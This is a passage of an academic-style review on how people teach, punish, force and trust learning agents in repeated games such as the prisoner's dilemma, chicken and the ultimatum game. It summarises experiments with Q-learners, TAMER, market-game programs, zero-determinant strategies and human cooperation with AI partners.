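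The dog stood in a row of four tiles with its home at the right-hand end, and it had to learn to head right from every tile. It started next to its home, so a teacher first had to lure it away to reach the other tiles, then teach it to head back. A "brain scanner" showed participants the dog's current values, its planned moves and how their feedback would change the values. They had 40 steps to teach each dog.

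Chuang and colleagues proved that a perfect teacher needs the same number of steps for every learner in the study. This is because the teacher can choose a reward that puts the dog's last move anywhere in the learner's ranking of moves, whatever the update rule. They estimated that a perfect teacher needs 11 steps on average. Human teachers did much worse, and their success depended heavily on the learner.

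| Learner | Successful sessions | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, discount factor 0 | 56% | 18.3 |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.1 | 51% | 18.9 |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.45 | 42% | 18.5 |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.9 | 28% | 17.2 |
| Action-signalling learner | 35% | 17.6 |
| Any of these, with a perfect teacher | 100% | 11 |

The Q-learner with a discount factor of 0 did significantly better than both the one at 0.9 and the action-signalling learner. The update rule may explain why the higher discount factor did worse. The learning rate was 0.9, so a full reward of 1 for a move on one tile gives that move a value of 0.9. If the dog later steps onto that tile and the person does nothing, a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 still reinforces the step, raising its value from 0 to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. With a discount factor of 0, the value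 stays at 0 and each reward affects only the move that earned it.

The action-signalling learner, by contrast, was slow to revise its estimate once it was confident that a move was correct, so the early luring was hard to undo. A perfect teacher avoids this by keeping the early rewards small. Chuang and colleagues' proof also allows rewards of any size, but participants had a slider that ran from −1 to 1, so anyone who had given large rewards early on might need several punishments to reverse the lesson.

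Chuang and colleagues point out that their result conflicts with that of Ho and colleagues, who found action-signalling learners easier to train than Q-learners, but they caution that the two studies used different tasks and participants. The studies may agree more than they appear to, because in both, people seem to have treated each reward as a judgment of the move just made. A Q-learner with a discount factor of 0 uses rewards the same way, and unlike the action-signalling learner in Chuang and colleagues' study, it unlearns old lessons easily.

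This preference for short-sighted learners becomes a problem in a social dilemma. A dog's trainer can immediately attach any reward to any move without giving anything up. In a prisoner's dilemma, a person can respond to a defection only in the next round, after the machine has collected the payoff for it. That is too late to deter a learner with a discount factor of 0 and a memory of the last round. Tit-for-tat makes steady cooperation the best policy only if the discount factor is at least 2/3. Of the four Q-learners in the study, only the one at 0.9 meets that threshold, and people had the least success in training it.

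People's difficulty with that learner may not carry over either. A person can use tit-for-tat effectively without understanding the learner, because it requires no estimate of how rewards spread through a table of values. Nobody in these experiments had a simple rule like this to follow.

### What changes the amount of feedback

Some designers make their programs ignore future rewards because of how people give feedback. One such method, TAMER, predicts how much reward a person will give for each possible action and chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Its designers reasoned that a person who praises an action has already considered where it will lead, so the program does not need to add up future rewards itself.

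In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had students train a TAMER program to play Tetris. The program learned during the session from button presses that signalled reward or punishment. In one experiment, 27 students knew that the program was learning from them, while 30 believed that they were critiquing a recording, although a program was learning from them too. The groups gave feedback about equally often, and their programs ended up playing about equally well. On both measures, a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference over a difference by more than four to one.

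In the second experiment, the researchers varied the behaviour of the program that 79 students were training. One group's program always chose the move it rated highest. A second group's program chose worse moves whenever the student's feedback became less frequent. A third group's program chose worse moves on a schedule copied from someone else's session, so the timing did not depend on the student's own feedback.

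Knox and colleagues expected the program that responded to neglect to receive the most feedback and learn the most. In the full sample, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups, and the program that always chose its best move learned more than either of the others. The researchers then looked only at the 36 students whose programs had learned to play reasonably well. In this group, the program that responded to neglect received more feedback than the one that always chose its best move, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). They concluded that misbehaviour can increase feedback. The evidence is thin, because they selected a small group by its results and the difference was still uncertain. Even if the effect is real, the extra feedback did not lead to better play.

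In every condition of both experiments, students gave more reward than punishment. If people have the same tendency in a social dilemma, they may be slow to punish a machine that defects. But a button press is free and serves only to teach, while a move in a dilemma also determines what the person earns.

### Paying to make an AI fair

In the ultimatum game, what people do to teach a machine also affects their own earnings. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones.

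*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people responded to offers from other participants or from an AI. Those who knew that their answers would train an AI to make offers changed their answers in ways that would teach it to offer fair splits, whether or not they could benefit from the training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to a WashU news article, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024).

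An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), describes two such experiments. In the first, 213 people each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10 that offered them between $1 and $6. Half of the proposals came from an AI and half from other participants, but the source made no significant difference to the responses. The offers came in random order and no machine adapted to the participants during the session, so they were teaching an AI that they could not yet observe.

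Teaching the machine cost participants little. The researchers drew one round at random and paid each participant 5% of what they had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was drawn. If all six amounts came up equally often, a person who rejected every offer of $3 or less gave up about 5 cents on average. Larger stakes might change the result, because people accept unfair offers more often when more money is involved.

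The 110 people who believed they were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the 103 people in a control group who heard nothing about training. The groups did not differ on offers of $4 to $6. The trainers expected to face the AI in a later session at three times the bonus rate, so they might have rejected low offers to get better ones for themselves later.

A second experiment tested this explanation. Of 335 people, 127 expected to face the AI that they trained, 107 expected that only other people would face it, and 101 were in the control group. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, with no detectable difference between the two. WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior* describes a further version in which participants were told that nobody would face the AI afterwards. The results were similar, so future earnings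 can't be the whole explanation. However, in the two experiments from 2023, the trainers, unlike the control group, also saw a picture of a webcam in every round. Feeling watched may account for part of the difference.

The change in behaviour also outlasted the training. In the work published in 2024, people played again after hearing that their answers would no longer train an AI, and those who had trained one before kept responding as they had during training. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. People may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool told WashU that participants may not have felt a strong obligation to make AI more ethical.

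A follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), used situations in which fairness and self-interest called for different lessons. In three experiments, some participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they or other people would make in a later session. Someone who expected to make offers to this AI would earn the most by accepting unfair offers, which brought in money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers attribute this to intuition rather than deliberate calculation, although a deliberate wish for a fair AI could produce the same choices.

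These participants gave up money to influence a machine, but they were not trying to maximise their own later earnings. By contrast, in Dürsch and colleagues' market game, most people who tried to manipulate the computer did so for their own gain. They did not know the computer was learning, but their game was also different, so the comparison cannot show that people become fairer when they know a machine is learning.

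Punishment also costs more up front in the ultimatum game than in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A person who rejects a low offer always loses money in that round, while a person who punishes by defecting gains money in that round and loses some later only if the machine retaliates. People who will pay to discourage unfair offers might be even more willing to punish defection, but they would also have an easy excuse to stop cooperating.

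## Forcing: punishing defection or holding to one move

Punishing a machine for defecting works only if the machine gives weight to later rounds, because the punishment must make those rounds bad enough to outweigh what the machine gained. Commitment, or holding to one move until the machine yields, works even on programs that do not look ahead, but even when the machine yields, the result is often not mutual cooperation.

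### How long a punishment has to last

Suppose the person responds to a defection by defecting for the next k rounds, whatever the machine does in them, and then cooperates again. During the punishment the machine does best to defect too, because cooperating would earn it 0 instead of 1. With the standard payoffs, a defection therefore earns it 5 and then 1 in each of the next k rounds, while steady cooperation would have earned 3 in every round. It gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each round of punishment. With a discount factor of δ, the punishment deters defection only if

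δ + δ² + ... + δᵏ ≥ 1

One round of mutual defection is never enough punishment. A machine that always defected against it would earn 5 and 1 in turn, which averages 3, the same as cooperating. But the 5 comes first, and because δ is below 1, earlier payoffs count for more, so always defecting is worth more than cooperating.

| Rounds of punishment | Lowest discount factor that deters defection | Cost to the person |
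|---|---|---|
| 1 | None below 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 8 |
| Endless | 0.50 | 2 per round for the rest of the game |

Tit-for-tat, which has a threshold of 2/3, can deter defection with a single round of punishment because it stops punishing only after the machine cooperates. In that round the machine loses 3 instead of 2 and the person earns 5, so the person also gives up little by using tit-for-tat.

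The losses in the table are for a machine that would have gone back to cooperating by itself, so the person earns 1 in each punishment round instead of 3. The person loses 3 from an unanswered defection, so a two-round punishment is worthwhile if it prevents two later defections. If the machine was going to keep defecting, the person loses nothing by punishing it, since defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0.

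Punishing a defection for more than two or three rounds adds little deterrence and works badly when learners explore. A learner that moves at random in 10% of rounds will defect by accident about once in every 20 rounds, and if punishment never ended, the first accident would end cooperation permanently.

Another problem is that a learner with memory of only the last round can't tell the middle of a two-round punishment from the end, because both follow a round of mutual defection. When the person returns to cooperating, the learner may defect again, which starts another punishment.

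### Holding to one move

In the prisoner's dilemma, a person who always defects teaches the machine to defect. In chicken, however, the best reply to someone who always drives straight is to swerve, so holding to that move can teach the machine to swerve.

A best-response program that starts by driving on gives way after one round of mutual defection, and from then on the person gets 4 points a round and the program gets 1. A person who gave way from the start would have earned 1 point a round, so driving on earns 1 point less in the first round and 3 points more in each later round.

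Against a fictitious-play program that has seen the person swerve ten times, the standoff lasts eleven rounds. The person gives up 11 points during it and needs another four rounds to earn them back. A Q-learner with no memory and a discount factor of 0 also swerves eventually, because the value it assigns to driving on falls toward 0 while the value it assigns to swerving approaches 1.

The person can be bluffing, because the learning rules that Schipper studied ignore the other player's payoffs and so cannot distinguish a person who would hate to crash from one who prefers to drive on. He compares this to economic models of reputation, in which a long-lived player faces a series of short-lived opponents who are unsure of its payoffs. The more patient that player is, the closer it gets to the payoff of a Stackelberg leader. According to *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013), a stubborn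 player's lead over a best-response or fictitious-play program can grow without limit in any game where the leader earns more than the follower. In chicken, the lead grows by 3 points a round.

The program now makes the cooperative move every time, but it is submitting to a player who doesn't. The pair earns 5 points a round instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation, and only 1 of those 5 goes to the program. A driver who pushes a cautious self-driving car into yielding gets the same kind of result. A person who always swerves doesn't get mutual cooperation either, because a best-response program will keep driving straight.

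Committing to a single move leads to mutual cooperation only if cooperating is the best reply to cooperation. This is true in the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating together but a lone cooperator does worst. If a person keeps cooperating in this game, a program that plays the best response will come to cooperate too.

In chicken, the person needs a conditional rule instead. If the machine drives on while the person swerves, it earns 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. If the person then drives on for one round, the machine earns at most 1 instead of 3, so it loses at least 2. One round of punishment is therefore enough for a learner with a discount factor of at least 1/2, if it remembers the last round.

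### People against five learning programs

The market experiment by Dürsch and colleagues shows how people force programs whose learning rule they do not know. The programs learned during play, and the people tried to influence them.

In each round, both firms chose an output between 0 and 110 units. The price was 109 minus their combined output, or 0 if that was negative, and each unit cost 1 to produce. In equilibrium, each firm produces 36. A Stackelberg leader produces 54 and the follower 27, while two firms that cooperate produce 27 each.

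Of the study's 681 first-time players, 550 played online with the full history of the game on screen, 81 played online and saw only the previous round, and 50 played in a laboratory in Bonn. The online players competed for a place on a public high-score list and could play again as often as they liked. The laboratory participants played twice against the same type of program and earned about €10 on average.

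The researchers used best response, fictitious play, imitation, reinforcement learning and a rule called trial and error. Trial and error changes output by 4 units at a time, continues in the same direction while profit rises and turns back when profit falls. People in a pilot study had found the algorithms too easy to guess, so the researchers added random noise to every rule except reinforcement learning, which is already random.

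| Program | People's average output | Program's average output | First-time players' average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 52.0 | 27.8 | Slightly below the equilibrium profit of 1,296 |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 | Slightly below 1,296 |
| Fictitious play | 46.1 | 31.9 | Slightly below 1,296 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.5 | 35.7 | Clearly lower than against the three above |
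| Imitation | 46.4 | 48.4 | Less than half that against the first three |

The outputs in the table are for online players who could see the full history. People produced far more than the equilibrium amount against every program, and all the programs except imitation ended up producing less than the person. Repeat players generally earned more than first-time players, and their average profit against best response and fictitious play was higher than the equilibrium profit.

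Of the top 100 players, 52 played against reinforcement learning, 27 against trial and error and 21 against best response. The top player averaged 2,117 a round against a reinforcement learning program that had become stuck at an output of about 10. This was luck, because the player was new to the game and could see only the previous round.

### How the researchers detected teaching

A person who chooses a large output may be trying to teach the program or may just be acting out of habit. To tell which, Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player who could predict the program's next output exactly, including the noise, and always chose the most profitable reply for that round, ignoring any effect on the program's later behaviour. Repeat players earned more than the simulated player against best response, reinforcement learning, and trial and error, even though they could not predict the noise.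 They could only have earned more by influencing what the program did later. Against fictitious play and imitation, they earned less than the simulated player.

The researchers also counted how many people acted as leaders, which they defined as producing at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds. Against the best-response program, 19% of first-time players and 32% of repeat players were leaders. Against the trial-and-error program, the share rose from 14% to 25%. It did not rise against the other three programs.

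This measure is weaker evidence of teaching, because a person could produce the same amount every round without any idea of how the program learned. One person produced 55 units in all 40 rounds against best response and finished 57th overall. The increase among repeat players suggests that some had discovered what worked, although online players chose whether to come back and could pick the same opponent again.

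One participant's play is hard to explain as anything but teaching. Against the best-response program, this person repeated a cycle of four outputs, with small variations: 108, 70, 54 and 42. An output of 108 floods the market and loses 108 points. The program then expects another 108 and produces nothing, so the person can produce 70 and earn 2,660. Over the next two rounds, the program's output rises to 19 and then 27, and the person earns 1,890 and 1,638. The person averages 1,520 a round, more than the 1,458 that a steady leader earns and only 2 points below the best possible cycle. The program averages about 420, compared with 729 for an ordinary follower. After two of three games against this program, the participant commented "tried to trick him" and "tricked him".

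The researchers counted a player as trying to get the program to cooperate if the player produced at most 30 units in each of the first five rounds. No more than 3% of players did this against any program except the imitation program, where the share rose from 1% among first-time players to 16% among repeat players. The only pair that cooperated for long did so because a reinforcement program got stuck at about 27 units and the player matched it.

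People played less aggressively when their pay depended on their profits. Average output was 42.3 in the laboratory group paid this way and 48.7 online. Two more laboratory groups, one paid a fixed €10 and one unpaid, produced about as much as the online players, so the difference came from the incentives and not from playing at home.

People also seem to push programs harder than they push each other. In an earlier experiment with a similar game, human pairs produced about 9% less than the equilibrium amount. People facing programs produced 33% more overall and 17% more in the laboratory. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care less about being fair to a program, or may think a person would be harder to fool.

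### Why imitation resisted exploitation

In this market, both firms receive the same price, so the one that produces more earns more as long as the price is above cost. Suppose the person tries to lead by producing 54 while the imitator produces 36. The person earns 972 and the imitator 648, so the imitator switches to 54 too, which brings their combined output to 108 and leaves both earning nothing. If the person then cuts back to 27, the person becomes the follower, earning 729 to the imitator's 1,458, and the imitator has no reason to change.

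The imitator copies a lower output only when both firms are losing money, since the smaller producer then loses less. According to *Evolving Rules* (2025), early theoretical work showed that markets of best-response firms converge to the equilibrium, while markets of imitators converge to the competitive outcome, where profits disappear. When people played against the imitator, profits also fell over time on both sides. The imitator was the only program that earned more than its human opponents, and even the best players earned less than the equilibrium profit against it.

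This result led three of the same researchers to look for a general explanation. In *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010), they imagined the toughest possible opponent, one that knows the imitator's rule and first move, never makes a mistake and cares only about its lead over the imitator. They proved that in many two-player games where both sides have the same options, including every such game with two moves, this opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest possible gap in a single round. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception, because the opponent can always beat the move the imitator has just copied.

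In chicken, if the imitator starts by swerving, a person who drives on gets 4 to the imitator's 1. But the imitator then copies that move and drives on forever, so in each later round the person gets 1 by swerving or 0 by driving on. Over a long game, the person earns the highest total by swerving every time, which gives both players 3 per round. An imitator that starts by cooperating therefore gives its partner a strong reason to cooperate, as grim trigger does, although it has no rule about punishment.

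### Fixing the relation between two payoffs

An imitator limits how far its partner can get ahead. A zero-determinant strategy goes further and fixes a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs in a long game, whatever the partner does. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered these strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategies require memory of only the previous round. In the experiments below, fixed-rule programs used them against people. The programs influenced the people but did not learn themselves.

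An extortionate strategy guarantees its user a larger share of whatever the players earn above the payoff for mutual defection. With the standard payoffs and an extortion factor of 3, the relation is

program's average − 1 = 3 × (person's average − 1)

One program that enforces this relation never cooperates after the person defects. It cooperates with probability 9/13 after both cooperated, and 7/13 after it defected and the person cooperated.

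The relation follows from the difference between the program's chance of cooperating next and what it has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In a long game these differences must average out to zero, because a probability cannot keep rising or falling. In the table, each difference is exactly 1/13 of the amount by which that round's payoffs depart from the relation, so those departures must average out to zero too.

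| Program's move, person's move | Change in the program's cooperation | (Program's payoff − 1) − 3 × (person's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 9/13 − 1 = −4/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 − 1 = −13/13 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | 7/13 − 0 = 7/13 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Defect, defect | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

If the person always cooperates and the program cooperates in a share x of rounds, then x = (9/13)x + (7/13)(1 − x), so x is 7/11. The person averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, and the program averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73. Their surpluses over 1 are 0.91 and 2.73, which gives the factor of 3. A person who always defects gets only 1, so the person still does better by cooperating, but the program gains three points for every point the person gains.

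A generous zero-determinant strategy gives the advantage to the person instead of the program. One version always cooperates after the person cooperates. After the person defects, it cooperates with probability 2/11 if it cooperated in that round and 4/11 if it defected. If both always cooperate, each earns an average of 3. Otherwise, the program's average falls below 3 by three times as much as the person's. A person who always defects averages 2.23 and leaves the program with 0.69.

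A person could use either strategy on a learning agent, at least roughly, by choosing moves at random with these probabilities. For always cooperating to be its best response, a learner that remembers the last round would need a discount factor of at least about 0.77 against this extortionate strategy and 0.81 against the generous one. These thresholds come from the same kind of comparison that gave 2/3 for tit-for-tat. Extortion would not produce mutual cooperation, because the person would still defect in 4 of every 11 rounds.

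### Extortion and generosity against people

People did not give in to extortion in the first laboratory test. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched participants with extortionate or generous programs. The extortionate programs outscored every person they faced but earned less than the generous ones. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate programs, which reduced their own payoffs but reduced the programs' payoffs more. The researchers interpreted this as punishment for unfairness.

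Those participants played 60 rounds and did not know that their partner was a program. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) varied both conditions. In that study, 256 students played 60 or 500 rounds against one of the two programs described above, and half of the students knew that their partner was a computer.

When people did not know they were playing a program, generosity earned the program more than extortion did, in both 60-round and 500-round games. When they knew, the two strategies earned about the same over 60 rounds, but extortion earned more over 500 rounds, which gave people more time to learn.

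| 500 rounds, people knew | Extortionate program | Generous program |
|---|---|---|
| Program's average payoff | 2.94 | 2.26 |
| Person's average payoff, worked out from the fixed relation | 1.65 | 2.75 |
| People's cooperation, first 100 rounds | 56% | 51% |
| People's cooperation, last 100 rounds | 76% | 72% |

People cooperated at similar rates with both kinds of program, but with extortion the two players together earned less, about 4.6 points a round compared with 5.0. Extortion still worked for the program because people accepted a much smaller share. In the last 60 rounds, the extortionate programs averaged 3.13 points a round, more than they could have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

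Wang and colleagues think that people demand less fairness from a machine than from another person. People who knew their partner was a computer were more willing to cooperate after it defected, which supports this explanation. The study had only 32 people in each condition, but it shows that people's beliefs about a partner can change how well the same fixed rule works on them.

People may have resisted extortion for a reason other than a desire to punish. Spanknebel and Pawelzik (2015), in *Dynamics of Human Cooperation in Economic Games*, simulated players who had no such desire. Each player had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. Every payoff made the player more likely to repeat its move the next time the partner's previous move was the same, and larger payoffs had a larger effect.

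The simulated players' cooperation rose from 47% to 76% against the generous program and fell from 47% to 24% against the extortionate one. In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, people's cooperation rose from 30–40% to 70–80% with generosity and stayed at 30–40% with extortion. The extortionate program always defects after the other player defects, so a player who responds to defection with defection gets 1 point every round, and each point reinforces the habit. A memoryless Q-learner keeps defecting against tit-for-tat for a similar reason.

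The model also predicted people's final cooperation fairly well from their first ten rounds, so some of the apparent punishment may have been slow learning. The model does not directly explain why knowing about the computer matters, since that knowledge leaves the payoffs unchanged. But the knowledge could change how willing people are to cooperate at the start, and in the model small initial differences can lead to opposite outcomes.

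### When people do the extorting

People also try extortion on each other. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion destroyed cooperation.

Power also helps players extort their partners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one treatment allowed partners to be replaced. The more powerful players in that treatment averaged 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 cents if they did not. Their partners averaged 16.1 cents against extorters and 22.1 cents against non-extorters.

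Retaliation does not necessarily make an extorter more cooperative. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that players who behaved extortionately outscored their partners but earned less than generous players until the researchers added a €10 bonus. Their partners often defected in response, at a cost to themselves, but the extorters did not become more willing to cooperate after a partner cooperated. All the players in these three experiments were human, and a learning agent that maximizes only its own payoff would lack the human motive to resist an unfair split.

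### Selfish and fairness-minded learners

A player can use conditional pressure without trying to get ahead. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of programs that adjusted their strategies between games by trying small changes, and compared two learning rules. A selfish learner kept a change if it raised its own payoff. A fairness-minded learner usually tried to raise the pair's total payoff when the two earned about the same, and to reduce the gap when they did not.

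In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperated lost 1 point and the other player gained 2. Only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, but most pairs did when one of the two learners was fairness-minded.

The researchers also started pairs in mutual defection to see how they escaped. Because the payoffs were equal, the fairness-minded learner tried to raise the total and began to cooperate occasionally. This lowered its own payoff at first. But by making its cooperation depend on the other's behaviour, it could reach a strategy against which the selfish learner did best by cooperating. The selfish learner then changed its behaviour to raise its own payoff.

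In chicken, two selfish learners often settled into one always swerving and the other always driving on. Which one gave way depended on chance and their starting strategies. If one learner was fairness-minded, the pair usually reached mutual cooperation in games where cooperating earned more than taking turns, as it does with the payoffs used here.

McAvoy and colleagues also analysed data from an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Selfish learning could not fully explain how the players behaved when they had to choose between a higher payoff and a fairer result.

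## Trusting: cooperating first and forgiving defection

In McAvoy and colleagues' simulations, pairs escaped mutual defection when the fairness-minded learner began cooperating even though this lowered its own payoff. A person who trusts a machine accepts the same kind of loss, hoping that the machine will discover the rewards of mutual cooperation or stop retaliating.

### What trust can teach a learner

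A Q-learner cannot learn that mutual cooperation earns 3 until both sides have cooperated in the same round. Tit-for-tat makes this unlikely once both are defecting. Suppose a learner prefers defection in every state but chooses at random in 10% of rounds, so it cooperates in 5% of them. Against tit-for-tat, its first cooperation earns 0, and it earns 3 only if it cooperates again in the next round, which happens about once in 400 rounds. If the person instead cooperates in every round, the learner earns 3 about once in 20 rounds.

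In the other 19 rounds, however, it earns 5 by defecting, so even a patient learner learns to defect if the person always cooperates. Trust can give the learner its first experience of mutual cooperation, but the person then has to make further cooperation depend on what the learner does.

Trust can also end a cycle of retaliation. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting from then on, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Kasberger and colleagues point out that tit-for-tat cannot correct such errors. A person playing against a tit-for-tat machine can end the cycle by cooperating once when it is their turn to defect. The machine is about to cooperate, so the person earns 3 points instead of 5 in that round, but then 3 instead of 0 in the next. In a long game, this is worth doing if the person's discount factor is at least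 2/3.

Some learning agents may end up reciprocating cooperation but never offering it first, which takes very little trust. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes simulated agents that learned the probability of cooperating after a partner cooperates (reciprocity) and after a partner defects (forgiveness). The faster learners soon lost almost all their forgiveness, while some slower ones kept high values of both. When partners nearly always defect, an agent's forgiveness falls quickly but its reciprocity barely changes, because the agent rarely encounters cooperation and so has little chance to unlearn its response. The simulations didn't include people, but a person who cooperated once with such an agent would probably get cooperation back.

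### What trust costs

With the standard payoffs, a person who cooperates while the machine defects gets 0, which is 1 less than they would get from mutual defection. Each later round of mutual cooperation gives them 3, which is 2 more than mutual defection would. One round of mutual cooperation therefore makes up for two unreturned cooperations.

If the game may end after any round, the later gains count for less. With a continuation probability of δ, a person who cooperates k times without return and then enjoys lasting mutual cooperation expects 3δᵏ/(1 − δ) in total. Mutual defection throughout is worth 1/(1 − δ). Trust therefore pays if

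δᵏ ≥ 1/3

When δ is 0.5, the person can afford one unreturned cooperation. At 0.8 they can afford four, and at 0.9 they can afford ten.

The person also doesn't know whether the machine will respond. Suppose cooperating four times without return has a 20% chance of leading to lasting cooperation. The person loses 4 points and gains an expected 0.4 points in each later round, so they need ten more rounds to break even. Trusting the machine is therefore more worthwhile in a long game than in a short one, especially if the machine learns slowly and may need many rounds before it changes.

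### How often to forgive

A person who forgives every defection is back to cooperating unconditionally, but one who forgives none may never get out of a cycle of retaliation. Suppose the person plays tit-for-tat but lets a defection pass with probability f. For a learner that remembers the last round, a single defection still gains 2 at once, but the expected loss in the next round falls from 3δ to 3δ(1 − f), where δ is its discount factor. Cooperation is at least as good when

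f ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ)

The person can forgive about one defection in four when the discount factor is 0.9, but none when it is 2/3. The generous zero-determinant strategy also forgives only some defections, with fixed probabilities.

Too much forgiveness can do harm long before the person notices. Suppose a memoryless learner with a learning rate of 0.15 has settled on cooperation, with values of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and the person keeps cooperating whenever the learner defects at random. After four of these defections, the value of defecting has risen to 2.9, still below that of cooperating. The fifth raises it to 3.2, and the learner switches to defection. If the learner explores in 10% of rounds, five defections take about 100 rounds, and until then the person's forgiveness appears to be working.

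*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, 2013) studied simple fixed rules in a version of the game where players take turns and sometimes make mistakes. Forgiveness also helped keep cooperation stable there, even when some rules exploited others.

### Trusting a machine in a game played once

People may be unwilling to accept these losses from a machine. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested this in nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game once, against either another person or an AI. The AI did not learn, and it cooperated at random, as often as people in the same role had cooperated with each other. Participants knew which kind of partner they had, but they could not teach it anything in a single game.

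In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give each player 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The table also includes a prisoner's dilemma, chicken and a stag hunt.

| Game and role | Expected a person / an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person / an AI |
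|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

What people expected of the AI did not differ significantly from what they expected of a person, so a belief that the AI would be selfish does not explain why they cooperated with it less. They were as willing to make the first move with an AI as with a person. The large drop in cooperation came when people knew that their partner had cooperated and that they themselves could gain by defecting. In the stag hunt, where they would have lost points by defecting on a cooperator, they cooperated with the AI about as often as with a person. This suggests that they defected more for the extra money than to beat a machine.

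The ninth experiment used a new game in which a person or an AI could do the participant a favour with no chance of gaining from it. When the favour came from a person, 43% of recipients returned it, compared with 22% when it came from an AI. People who exploited an AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

These results are encouraging for the first step of teaching by trust, but not for what happens once the machine cooperates. A person who has brought a machine to cooperate can then earn 5 instead of 3 by defecting, which teaches the machine that cooperation earns 0. In the Trust game, trusting is worthwhile for the first player only if the chance of a fair response is at least 43%. People responded fairly to the AI only 34% of the time, so an AI that learned from its own results would have learned to stop trusting them. Karpus and colleagues raise the same concern about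 future machines that learn from how people treat them.

The pattern may not hold everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. Second players in Japan cooperated with 66% of people and 56% of AI partners, but the difference was not significant. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were 41% and 42%. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI reported average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

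The difference between the countries was clear in the Trust game but not statistically significant among prisoner's dilemma players who expected cooperation. The comparison covers only two countries, with participants recruited through a different website in each. Still, it shows that readiness to exploit a cooperative AI is not universal. People also played these games only once, with partners that did not learn.

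It also matters who receives the machine's earnings. In a dictator game, one player decides how much money to give the other. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* reports that people were willing to share almost twice as much with a machine when they knew a person would get its earnings as when they had no information about the earnings. In groups, the AI label may matter less than how the members behave. In *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, where participants saw only anonymous, combined results, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found that a group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the label did not.

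### Trusting a machine in a repeated game

*Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) tested how willing people were to cooperate first when the partner could reward it later. In an online experiment, 1,847 people each played ten supergames of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 120, 90, 40 and 0. The continuation probability was 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85, depending on the group.

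Some participants faced other people. Others faced an imitator, which picked one of those people at random for each supergame and copied how that person had behaved in similar situations. A third group faced an optimiser, a reinforcement learning program trained against the imitator to maximise its own payoff. Participants knew which kind of partner they had. Neither program learned during play, so participants could influence a program's next move but not the rule it used to choose moves.

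The researchers compared people's opening moves with a theoretical threshold for the continuation probability:

δ* = 1 − (reward − punishment)/(temptation − sucker's payoff)

In the experiment, this threshold is 1 − 50/120, or about 0.583. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 0.6. The thresholds for grim trigger are lower, at 0.375 in the experiment and 0.5 with the standard payoffs, but they don't account for the risk of cooperating with somebody who defects.

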